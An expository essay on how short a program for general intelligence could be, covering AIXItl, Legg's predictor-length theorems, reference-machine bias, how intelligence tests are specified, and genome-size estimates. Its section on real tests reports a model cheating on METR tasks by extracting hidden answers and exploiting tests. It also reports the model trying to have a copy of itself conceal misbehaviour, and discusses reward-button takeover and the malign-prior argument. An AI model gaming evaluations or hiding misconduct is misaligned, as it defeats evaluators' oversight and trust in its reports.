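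A candidate that simply claimed a million every time would win, so AIXItl admits only candidates with a proof that they never claim too much. The limit on a claim is the reward that the candidate can expect on average over all possible worlds, with AIXI's weights. That average is incomputable, but a candidate can still justify a lower figure by counting only the worlds that have already printed the right percepts. Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of a chosen length n, checks which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs they are about. It then repeats the following cycle:

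1. Run every remaining candidate on the history so far, for at most t steps. A candidate that takes longer gets a claim of 0 for this cycle.
2. Find the candidate with the highest claim and carry out its action.
3. Receive the next percept and add it to the history.

Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 10^9, that is about 10^39 steps, which would take 40 trillion years per action at 10^18 steps a second. With l = 10^9, Turing's figure for the imitation game, the factor 2^l is about 10^301,000,000. The proof search takes on the order of n² · 2^n steps. Hutter expects this to be far more than all the later cycles combined, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

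The program for AIXItl, by contrast, is very short. It needs an interpreter, a proof checker with its axioms, and the three limits l, t and n, which take few bits if they are round numbers. If AIXItl did match every program within its limits, the program for a human-level agent could be almost as short as the proof checker.

Hutter said that AIXItl would outperform people if any program does, but the theorem behind this is narrower. He proved that AIXItl's claims are always at least as high as those of any candidate within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never claims too much. A program might act very well and have no such proof. It could pass the check by always claiming 0, which is never too much, but then AIXItl would practically never choose it. Nobody has such a proof for a human brain, and it isn't obvious that a program with human abilities would have a short one.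 Hutter acknowledged the problem, but doubted that beyond a certain level of complexity a program could produce good actions without something like a justification for them.

Another difficulty is that AIXItl may switch to a different candidate in every cycle. The new candidate may not continue the plan behind the earlier actions, just as a good chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through may not know what the plan was.

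Hutter also considered that evolution, which used an enormous amount of computation, might have stored information in our genes that a short algorithm couldn't rediscover in a reasonable time. In that case, he wrote, intelligence "could be something complicated" after all.

### What the equation takes as given

Someone has to supply AIXI's reward, and the equation works equally well with any reward values. It also requires a choice of reference machine, and a bad choice can severely bias the prior.

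The choice of horizon m can change what the agent does. The agent with the two buttons chose differently when it had three presses left instead of one. In an example from Hutter, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays earn a reward. If it lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, and an agent with an infinite horizon may put off its holiday forever and never earn anything. One remedy is to give later rewards less weight, but then somebody has to decide how much less. Hutter remarked that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

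AIXI's definition also assumes that the agent will survive. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, then stop for good before it can learn that batteries need charging. Hutter concluded that a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, "which may not be that rudimentary at all". Animals have reflexes and innate behaviour, and children have parents to look after them. If an artificial agent needs similar help, that help must either be built into the program, making it longer, or come from whoever looks after the agent.

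### An agent outside its own world

The battery is one example of a general problem. In the equation, actions go into the world and percepts come out, but nothing in the world can change how the agent chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game. A real agent, by contrast, runs on hardware that is subject to the same physics as everything around it.

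*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also rules out, from the start, any world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way.

An obvious fix is to stop treating actions as special and apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on a very simple world, where the reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They proved that an adversary can choose incomputable sequences of actions for which the predictor never properly learns this rule. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. If the predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, the predictor does learn every deterministic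 world of this kind. Whether it also learns worlds that involve chance is still an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. It gives both the agent and the worlds access to an oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. This makes the agent and the worlds equally powerful, so the agent can consider worlds that contain others like it. A program can approach both a suitable oracle and the agent in the limit, which is a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. A later variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions as well as the percepts it will receive from the world, and plans only one step ahead.

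In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and treated the agent as just some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, which they consider its most serious limitation. They also don't know how it would deal with the possibility of improving its own program.

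## Proofs that powerful computable predictors must be long

Solomonoff induction takes a few lines to define, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no computable predictor is both nearly as general and nearly as short, at least if "general" means able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

The conditions of the proof are generous to the predictor. A predictor is any program that reads the first k bits of a sequence, prints a guess at the next bit and halts. It has unlimited time and memory and can read as much of the sequence as it needs. It has learned the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so a trillion wrong guesses at the start don't matter. Every sequence is infinite and is the output of some program. "Complexity" means Kolmogorov complexity.

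### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

For any predictor p, we can construct a sequence on which p is wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of what p guesses before seeing any bits, and each later bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing all the bits before it. For example, if p guesses 0 at first and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat, the construction gives 101010..., which a predictor that looks for repeating patterns would learn easily. But the same construction gives a different sequence on which that predictor is always wrong.

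A program for the defeating sequence needs only p and a few lines that run p and flip its answers. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of those few lines. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn the defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Hence n < K(p) + c, or

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. Predicting with probabilities doesn't avoid this, because the defeating sequence can always continue with the bit to which p assigns the lower probability, and p then does hardly better than a coin toss.

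A short predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. If you repeat a string of a million coin flips forever, the result has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will eventually learn it. Legg shows that no short predictor can learn certain other sequences of similar complexity. To build one, he runs all the predictors shorter than n bits side by side, and at each step writes the opposite of the bit predicted by whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. If one of them stopped making mistakes, it would eventually have the fewest, and the next bit would then be the opposite of its prediction. So none of them learns the sequence, although a program only slightly longer than n bits can print it.

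### The number that the search needs

The bound is close to exact, because Legg also describes a predictor that is barely longer than it has to be. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and looks for one that has printed the bits seen so far. The difficulty is knowing how long to wait, since the predictor can't tell a stalled program from a slow one. Legg therefore builds in a number h, which counts the programs of up to n bits that never stop producing output. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor does the following:

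1. It runs the programs until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
2. Among those h programs, it looks for the ones whose first k bits match the sequence so far.
3. It predicts the next bit from the first matching program in the list, or a fixed bit if none matches.

The first step always finishes, because h programs are certain to print that many bits. Suppose n is 2, which allows seven programs, counting the empty one. Three of them print forever, so h is 3, and a fourth prints five bits and then stalls. From the sixth bit on, only the three that print forever can reach the required length. If h were set to 4, the predictor would wait forever for a fourth program to print its sixth bit. If h were set to 2, the predictor could keep leaving out the slowest of the three and never learn that program's sequence.

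There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h fits in n + 1 bits, plus about 2 · log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits. The search routine adds a length that doesn't depend on n.

No fixed program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor would need only that program, the search routine and n, which takes about 10 bits to write when n is 1,000. For large n, the whole predictor would then be much shorter than n bits, which the theorem rules out. By the same argument, no program much shorter than n bits can print h.

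One line of English is enough to define h as the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop producing output. The line is short because it doesn't include a method for finding that number. Solomonoff's definition is also short because it leaves out how to tell when an estimate of his sum is good enough. The search routine in Legg's predictor is short too, and the other n bits determine when it stops waiting.

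### Predictors that nobody can prove correct

Legg also proved a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which every sufficiently strong, consistent formal system leaves some true statements unproved. Legg's version concerns statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". Infinitely many of these are true for each n, but for each consistent formal system that can express them, there is a number m such that the system can't prove any true statement of this form with n above m.

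Suppose that it could, for some large n. A short program could go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one about a predictor for this n, and print the predictor. The program would consist of the axioms, the search loop and the number n, so its length would be about log₂ n bits plus a constant. But any predictor it printed would have a complexity of about n or more, so for large n no program that short could print one. Legg puts m at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, and a predictor of that size would take only about 125 bytes.

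Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) conclude in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that the design of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This need not be a serious obstacle, because evolution produced people without any proofs about them, and engineers train neural networks without proving what the networks will learn. The result is more of a problem for Hutter's and Schmidhuber's designs, which use a new program only after proving something about it, although they need to prove different properties from those the paper considers.

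### Why people are exempt

The theorem gives no minimum length for human-level intelligence, because people don't meet its standard. If a computer could simulate a particular person, the same construction would give a sequence of bits that this person guesses wrong every time, yet we would still call the person intelligent. Legg extends the theorem to agents that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring a reward, but it still applies only to agents that can succeed in every environment up to complexity n.

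The sequences that require long predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg gives one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit in under 2^n steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. If it can't learn a sequence, then any program that computes that sequence must take at least 2^n steps to print the nth bit for infinitely many n. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Bill Hibbard, 2008) quotes physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. From the 400th bit on, 2^n is larger than that, so it's hard to see how a person, or anything else, could ever have needed to predict such a sequence.

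Like the other universal searches, this short predictor is useless in practice. With 100 bits of data, a single prediction may take about 6 × 10^60 steps, or 2 × 10^35 years at 10^18 steps a second. But it shows that length isn't the obstacle, at least for sequences the physical world could produce.

The sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also fast to compute, because each new bit requires only running the predictor once and flipping its prediction. A longer program might learn that sequence, but so would the short, slow one above. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how long a program must be to predict well within a limited time, which is the case that matters for AI. Legg thought a useful theory would have to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and probably also consider how quickly the predictors learn. He expected this to be much harder to analyse.

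Such a bound also does not imply that a longer program must be more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes this point in *Complexity and Intelligence* about a similar theorem, by which a program that solves the halting problem for all machines up to some size must be about that size itself. He points out that adding random bits would make the program longer without making it any better at mathematics, and says he would be astonished if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. Legg's predictor likewise needs exactly the right h, and replacing h with a random number of the same length would almost certainly ruin it.

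Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a vast civilisation eventually evolves. That civilisation still couldn't solve some problems about other 400-bit programs, so its existence wouldn't contradict the theorem. Nobody has such a program, but bounds of this kind can't rule one out.

### Hiding information in the reference machine

Building h into the reference machine would make the program look short, because the predictor would then need only the search routine. Legg's result still holds on that machine, because the theorem's constant c depends on the machine and can be large enough to make up the difference.

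Hibbard gives an extreme example of this for the intelligence score Υ, which weights each world by the length of its shortest program. For any world, such as a game of chess, there is a universal machine on which the one-bit program 1 runs that world. Programs that begin with 1 to 20 zeros followed by a 1 never halt, and programs that begin with 21 zeros run their remaining bits on an ordinary universal machine. The chosen world then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a millionth. If that world is chess, a program that can only play chess will therefore score higher than almost any agent that plays chess worse.

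Hibbard concludes that the measure needs some constraint on the machine. He considers worlds with a finite number of states that never return to an earlier state, and gives the same weight to all worlds of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, because past events can't be used to predict future rewards. A useful measure must therefore favour some worlds over others. Hibbard suggests writing the worlds in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum length so that a few very short programs can't dominate. He acknowledges that this favours worlds that resemble ours, which means he is deliberately building some knowledge of physics into the machine.

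A bad choice of universal machine harms an agent more than a predictor. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, they build a machine that gives nearly all the weight to one particular world. This world behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of worlds as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. If the usual mixture keeps only a thousandth of the weight, AIXI expects at most about a thousandth of the maximum reward from deviating. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it, and because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards.

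Suppose AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy and do worse than random guessing. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", Leike and Hutter can find a machine on which it scores close to the maximum of Υ. Forcing the agent to explore more removes the dependence on the machine in the long run, but the agent then has to try things that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

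One reply is that a small, natural machine can't have a long string built into it. A thousand-bit h, for example, won't fit into the 135-bit rule table of Neary and Woods's 6-state machine. But the machine's size has to be measured in a language other than its own, because any machine can have a very short description in its own language.

Leike and Hutter calculate that an interpreter for their bad machine, written for an ordinary machine, needs to be roughly as long as an ordinary interpreter plus the hidden policy. Requiring a short interpreter therefore makes it hard to hide a million-bit mind, which would usually make the interpreter about a million bits longer, but does little to exclude a short, foolish policy like "do nothing", which adds almost no length. Checking how many extra bits the bad machine needs to run ordinary programs doesn't help much either, because it needs only about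 10 if the threshold is a thousandth.

When measuring the length of an intelligent program, the main concern is a long policy hidden in the machine that runs it. A simple remedy is to write an interpreter for the unfamiliar machine on an agreed one and add the interpreter's length to the program's, though this is hard when the machine is something like the cell chemistry that reads a genome. Leike and Hutter object that a rule about short interpreters only moves the choice to the agreed machine. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to avoid choosing at all. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines are the most natural, but no such distribution exists. The choice therefore remains partly arbitrary, though this hardly matters for a program of a billion bits.

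In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) proposes abandoning program length as a guide to intelligence and instead preferring the "weakest" rules that fit the examples, meaning those that apply to the widest range of cases. He considers this measure objective because there is no interpreter between the agent and the world. But his rules consist of statements from a finite set, which represents the agent's sensory and motor circuitry. The choice of that circuitry may therefore contain the information that could otherwise be hidden in a reference machine.

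## What it takes to state the problem: tests and goals

Listing all programs and testing each one requires a test that specifies the problem, and the method doesn't supply one. Hutter said that his own search was no help with poorly specified problems. The test for factoring is a single multiplication, but a test for intelligence may well be longer than the search program that uses it. A counting argument gives a rough estimate of how much longer.

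### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the test is an exam of yes-or-no questions with a fixed answer key, and the shortest program that really has the ability we want is L bits long. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits. If a wrong program gets each question right half the time, independently of the others, it passes k questions with probability 2^(−k). The expected number of wrong programs that pass the whole exam is therefore less than

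2^(L+1) · 2^(−k) = 2^(L+1−k).

If k is much smaller than L, the exam can't single out the right program, because many others will pass by luck. The expected number of lucky programs falls below one at k = L + 1, and below 0.001 with ten more questions. The exam therefore needs slightly more than L questions.

A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so the exam for it needs about 8 million answers. One person working eight hours a day, at ten seconds per answer, would take more than seven years to write the answer key.

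The exam would need fewer questions if each had more possible answers. A question with 1,024 equally plausible answers provides as much evidence as ten yes-or-no questions, so 800,000 of them would be enough. Ruling out programs that are nearly right would take more questions. A program that errs on one question in a hundred passes each question with probability 0.99, so each question provides only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, of evidence against it. If most of the wrong programs were that good, the exam would need about 550 million questions. Most programs are much worse, but the few that are that good will be the hardest to distinguish from a correct one.

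### Two ways to pass without the ability

A program can also pass without guessing, by storing the answer key and printing it. This takes k + c bits for k answers, where c is the length of the printing routine. If k is less than L − c, this lookup table is shorter than the program we want, so a search that starts with short programs will find the table first. An exam with a fixed key therefore needs at least about L answers, even if no wrong program passes by guessing.

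Adding questions doesn't help if a short program can generate them all, along with their answers. Suppose the examiner uses an m-bit generator that prints an endless series of arithmetic problems and their answers. A program that contains a copy of the generator can run it during the exam and repeat the answers. Its length is m + c bits, whether there are a hundred questions or a trillion. The eight million answers are therefore enough only if no program much shorter than eight million bits can print them.

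The examiner can prevent copying by using a program that generates new random questions for each candidate. For example, the generator could multiply two random 300-digit primes and ask for the factors. A copy of the generator wouldn't help a candidate, because it would produce different primes. A short program could still pass by trying every possible divisor, but a time limit would prevent that. In principle, a short test with a time limit can require a long program, because the fast methods may all be long. Nobody knows whether this is true of factoring, and nobody has a short generator whose questions require human-level intelligence.

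### Five candidate specifications

The proposals differ mainly in who supplies the missing information.

| Specification | What its author writes | What someone else supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter measure | One formula | A reference machine and unlimited computing |
| Finite exam | Questions and a long answer key | People who know the answers and keep them secret |
| Simulated world | Laws, a starting state and a rule for picking the winner | The choice of a world in which intelligence pays |
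| Imitation of people | A formula that scores predictions | The people, and recordings of what they do |
| Reward button | One input to the program | A person who watches and judges |

The Legg-Hutter measure is the score Υ that AIXI maximises. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out that nobody can compute it and that it does not account for how long the agent takes, so an agent that takes forever to choose its first move can score as high as one that moves at once. They propose picking worlds at random, favouring those that are both short to describe and quick to run, and averaging the agent's scores. The longer the test runs, the more accurate the average.

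This version needs extra rules to prevent agents from getting high scores by tricks. If the score were the total reward, an agent could do well by making random moves very fast, so the test uses the average reward per episode. If the score were the improvement from early episodes to late ones, an agent could fail on purpose at the start. Schaul and colleagues therefore let the agent practise unscored and decide when scoring begins, after which it can't return to practice. They also restrict the worlds to games and describe the games in a "suitably biased" language. Somebody has to design that language, and its bias is part of the specification.

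The bias is deliberate, as it was in Hibbard's proposal. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) says an agent should be universal "but biased towards our world". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that the unbiased theory doesn't provide a universal starting point for science or AI, even though computable approximations exist and predictions from different reference machines converge with enough data.

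A simulated world can have very short laws. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives lengths from 6 to 96 bytes for programs that run it, depending on the language. But even if something intelligent appears on the grid, the searcher still needs a rule for finding and extracting it, and that rule is another test for intelligence. Natural selection is a test that nobody had to write, but it rewards survival and reproduction rather than intelligence.

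A test based on imitation uses human behavior as the standard, as Turing's imitation game did. The scoring formula is short and can be the probability that the program assigned to what a person did next. Nearly all the information is in the recordings of people, including some that nobody would think to write down. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a program that imitates people well would very likely not take control of humanity and let it die out. No human has ever gained such control, so a program that did would be a very poor imitation.

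Recordings of what people do don't show what they are trying to do. Someone who loses at chess may have tried to win and failed, or tried to lose and succeeded. Preferring the shorter explanation doesn't settle which goal they had, because one can turn any explanation of the form "pursues this goal, with these mistakes" into "avoids the opposite goal, with these mistakes", and the second is only a few bits longer. A program that is supposed to help people get what they want has to choose between the two explanations, while a program that only copies behaviour does not.

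With a reward button, hardly any of the goal has to be written into the program. AIXI receives its reward as one more input, but a human operator still has to decide when to press the button, so the standard of success is in the operator's head. A written answer key can be used to grade any number of candidate programs, but an operator can't watch 2^100 of them, so the button is better suited to a single agent that learns. Even then, eight million yes-or-no judgements at one per second would take the operator three months, working day and night.

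The operator also has to be extremely reliable. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues warn in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that the results can be very bad if the reward differs from what the designers want "even only rarely". One error in a million in an exam's answer key hardly changes anyone's mark, but a reward-maximizing agent may find the one situation in a million where the reward is wrong and then spend all its time there. Taking over the button is one such situation, unless the reward somehow excludes it.

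### The general part and the human part

Some people on internet forums argue that the "general" in artificial general intelligence is the easy part. They think a few hundred lines of C could define the best general agent, and that most of the code in a human-level program would be for human abilities such as recognising objects by sight, using language, getting jokes and playing status games. On this view, the program would be long because people are specialised.

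Critics reply that the few hundred lines describe little more than brute-force search. Such a search is hard to beat when nothing is known about the problem in advance, but real problems are full of regularities, and a program with some of them built in will do far better. They also object that a giant table listing a response to every possible situation is also simple to define but isn't a realistic way to build anything. Defenders answer that AIXI learns from what it observes rather than blindly trying out solutions.

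The defenders' argument has merit if computing is unlimited, because AIXI could learn to see from its percepts and wouldn't need a vision module. With a realistic time limit, much of that knowledge probably has to be supplied as code or data. But a short general program doesn't make the specification short. If the goal is to match people across most cognitive tasks, someone has to say what those tasks are and what counts as doing them well, and for telling jokes, the only standard anyone has is what people laugh at.

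### How two real tests failed

SWE-bench Verified is a programming exam with 500 problems taken from bug reports and requests for 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model gets the report and the old code, and has to change the code to pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 candidates, and the exam became a standard measure for new models.

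In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, which is 82 of them:

- In 49 problems, the tests accepted only solutions that shared some detail with the original repair. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions, so many correct solutions failed with an import error.
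- In 26 problems, the tests also checked for things that the problem didn't ask for. One described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered two other issues that the original repair had dealt with at the same time.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

If nobody could pass those 82 problems except by luck or prior knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. The true maximum could be lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed.

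Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all of them could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the problem text. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the problem's ID.

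This is the answer-key program again, but with the key hidden inside a much larger program that can also do real programming. At 2,000 characters each, the key's 500 repairs would fit in a megabyte. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The two rounds of checking had taken more than 5,900 expert reviews.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had trouble with the scoring rule itself. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

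| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same attempts produced all three estimates, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate solutions that contained exploits to reveal the hidden tests. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". The examiners' expectations are part of the specification, but they aren't in the code that checks the answers. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how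 often a model cheats.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.) An automatic search can't make a judgement like that. If the checking code accepts an exploit, the search does too, and it will select the exploit whenever it is shorter than a legitimate solution.

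### Programs with aims of their own

A program can pass every test without cheating and still be dangerous if it has aims that the tests never reveal. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the universal prior, Solomonoff's weighting of programs by length, may favour such programs. His argument follows from counting only a program's length and ignoring its running time.

Xu's version of the argument starts with someone using the universal prior to predict what a person will type. One program that fits the data simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. The second may be shorter because the universe may have had a simpler beginning than the room, although picking out one person's typing is likely to be very complicated. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours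 and send out the predictions.

That third program may be very short. Xu guesses about 16 bytes for a universe with intelligent inhabitants: 6 for the Game of Life in the most compact language, 8 for a starting pattern, and 2 for a rule that reads bits off the grid. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The lower figures are very speculative because nobody has seen a pattern that small grow into anything intelligent.

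If the inhabitants work out that somebody might be using their universe to make predictions, they have a reason to predict correctly for a long time, so that their program keeps its weight while programs that predict wrongly lose theirs. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they can send a false one that serves their own aims. A switch from honest to dishonest behaviour would normally make a program longer, but here the inhabitants think of it themselves, so the program needs no extra code for it.

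They can also concentrate on decisions that matter to them. Xu guesses that they could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. This would give their predictions for the remaining cases 10^9 to 10^12 times more weight, which is worth 30 to 40 bits of program length.

Cohen and Hutter object that a simpler program can have the same advantage. If it helps to concentrate on important decisions that someone could exploit, a program can pick from those decisions directly, without simulating a civilisation that does so. The civilisation would also have to specify where in our world the data come from, so simulating one doesn't shorten that part of the program. They add that if a program that simulates a civilisation were the simplest explanation of the data, we should believe the same about everything we have ever observed.

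The disagreement depends on whether a program can specify "an important decision" in fewer bits by defining it directly or by simulating a world where intelligent life evolves. Cole Wyeth, who used to be sceptical of Christiano's argument, explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* why the simulation might be shorter. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to something that makes predictions; they could come from the inside of a star. An honest program needs extra bits to rule that out, while a program that simulates a civilisation interested only in decision makers needs almost none.

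Wyeth still thinks a lot must be true for the argument to work. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enough computing power to run huge numbers of simulations. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with rivals who want something else. Their program also loses weight each time they might have interfered but didn't. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, though he no longer thinks the argument is obviously wrong.

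Nobody can run the universal prior, and any search that people could run would have a strict time limit, which excludes programs that simulate universes. The limit has to be strict to exclude them, because a milder penalty on running time can be small. Levin search adds only the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, which is about 400 bits for 10^120 steps, Lloyd's figure for the whole history of our universe.

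A time limit doesn't exclude a smaller program that behaves well whenever it detects a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that this misbehaviour was easy to see. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

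## What the human genome says about program length

Evolution found a design for general intelligence, and people inherit it through DNA, which biologists have sequenced. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T, so each letter takes 2 bits. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* gives 2,875 million letters for chromosomes 1 to 22, 156 million for the X chromosome and 62 million for the Y. One copy of each comes to about 3.1 billion letters, which is 6.2 billion bits or 775 megabytes. Most cells also have a second copy of nearly everything, from the other parent, but the two copies are so alike that the second adds little information.

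The human genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human cortex has about 10^10 neurons and that listing their connections would take at least 10^15 bits. That is about 160,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, so a table showing which ones connect takes 302² bits, or about 91,000, and its genome has room for 200 million.

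The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. If the genome is the only source of a newborn brain's design, that design fits in 775 megabytes.

### Reducing the 775 megabytes

The best general-purpose methods compress a human genome by only about 25%, to about 580 megabytes. Reported reductions of more than 99% come from methods that store only the differences between one person's genome and a reference human genome. The compressed size then reflects the conditional complexity of one person's DNA given another's, so it doesn't help measure how much information it takes to specify a human from scratch.

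A bigger reduction comes from leaving out DNA that does nothing useful. Dynomight asks how short the DNA could be, after compression, if it still had to grow into a person with the same appearance and abilities. He guesses that between 2% and 25% of it would be enough, though nobody has measured the true fraction. His published answer is 60 to 750 megabytes, but it counts the 2 bits per letter twice. His figures for both copies of the genome give 30 to 375 megabytes.

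Other species suggest that the functional part of the human genome could be small. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Warren Smith, 2006) lists a pufferfish with about as many genes as a person but an eighth as much DNA. A lungfish has about 30 times as much DNA as a person.

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a well-known estimate, which the biologist PZ Myers quotes and attacks in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started with 800 million bytes for the genome, reduced them to 50 million by removing redundancy, and assigned half of those to the brain. He equated these 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he gives 23 million bytes for the whole genome rather than 50 million. He called the 16-fold reduction to 50 million lossless compression, but the best lossless methods save only a quarter.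 The 50 million figure makes more sense as a guess that about 6% of the sequence is useful.

Another approach is to count only the genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, puts this at roughly 125 million letters, or 250 million bits. He assumes "for the sake of argument" that half of it concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or 16 megabytes, about as much information as 25 million words of English. Nielsen guesses that this half contains the most interesting principles behind human thought, though he allows that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that our brains may be only a minor upgrade of theirs.

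Counting 2 bits per letter omits the bits needed to record where the differences are. Smith quotes the 2005 chimpanzee genome paper's figure of 35 million single-letter changes. Specifying their positions among 3.1 billion letters takes about 7.9 bits per change, and specifying which of the three other letters appears there takes another 1.6. These changes alone need about 330 million bits, more than Nielsen's total.

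Newer data also make Nielsen's count of letters look low. For *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025), Yoo, Rhie and colleagues sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost completely, including long repetitive stretches that earlier comparisons had skipped. They report that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another. Even the lowest figure would be about 390 million letters, three times Nielsen's number. But the range covers all the apes, not humans and chimpanzees specifically, and some of it reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. The parts that do line up are very similar. *MUMmer4*, which describes a program for comparing genomes, reports 98.07% identity between humans and chimpanzees over 2.78 billion letters.

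Much of the newly counted difference is in repetitive regions, such as the centromeres that cells use to pull chromosomes apart, and may have nothing to do with intelligence. Some of it is in duplicated stretches full of genes. Yoo and colleagues also identified human-specific genes, such as *NOTCH2NL*, that biologists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. Nielsen's 250 million bits are therefore probably too few to encode all the differences, but could still be far more than needed for those that affect intelligence.

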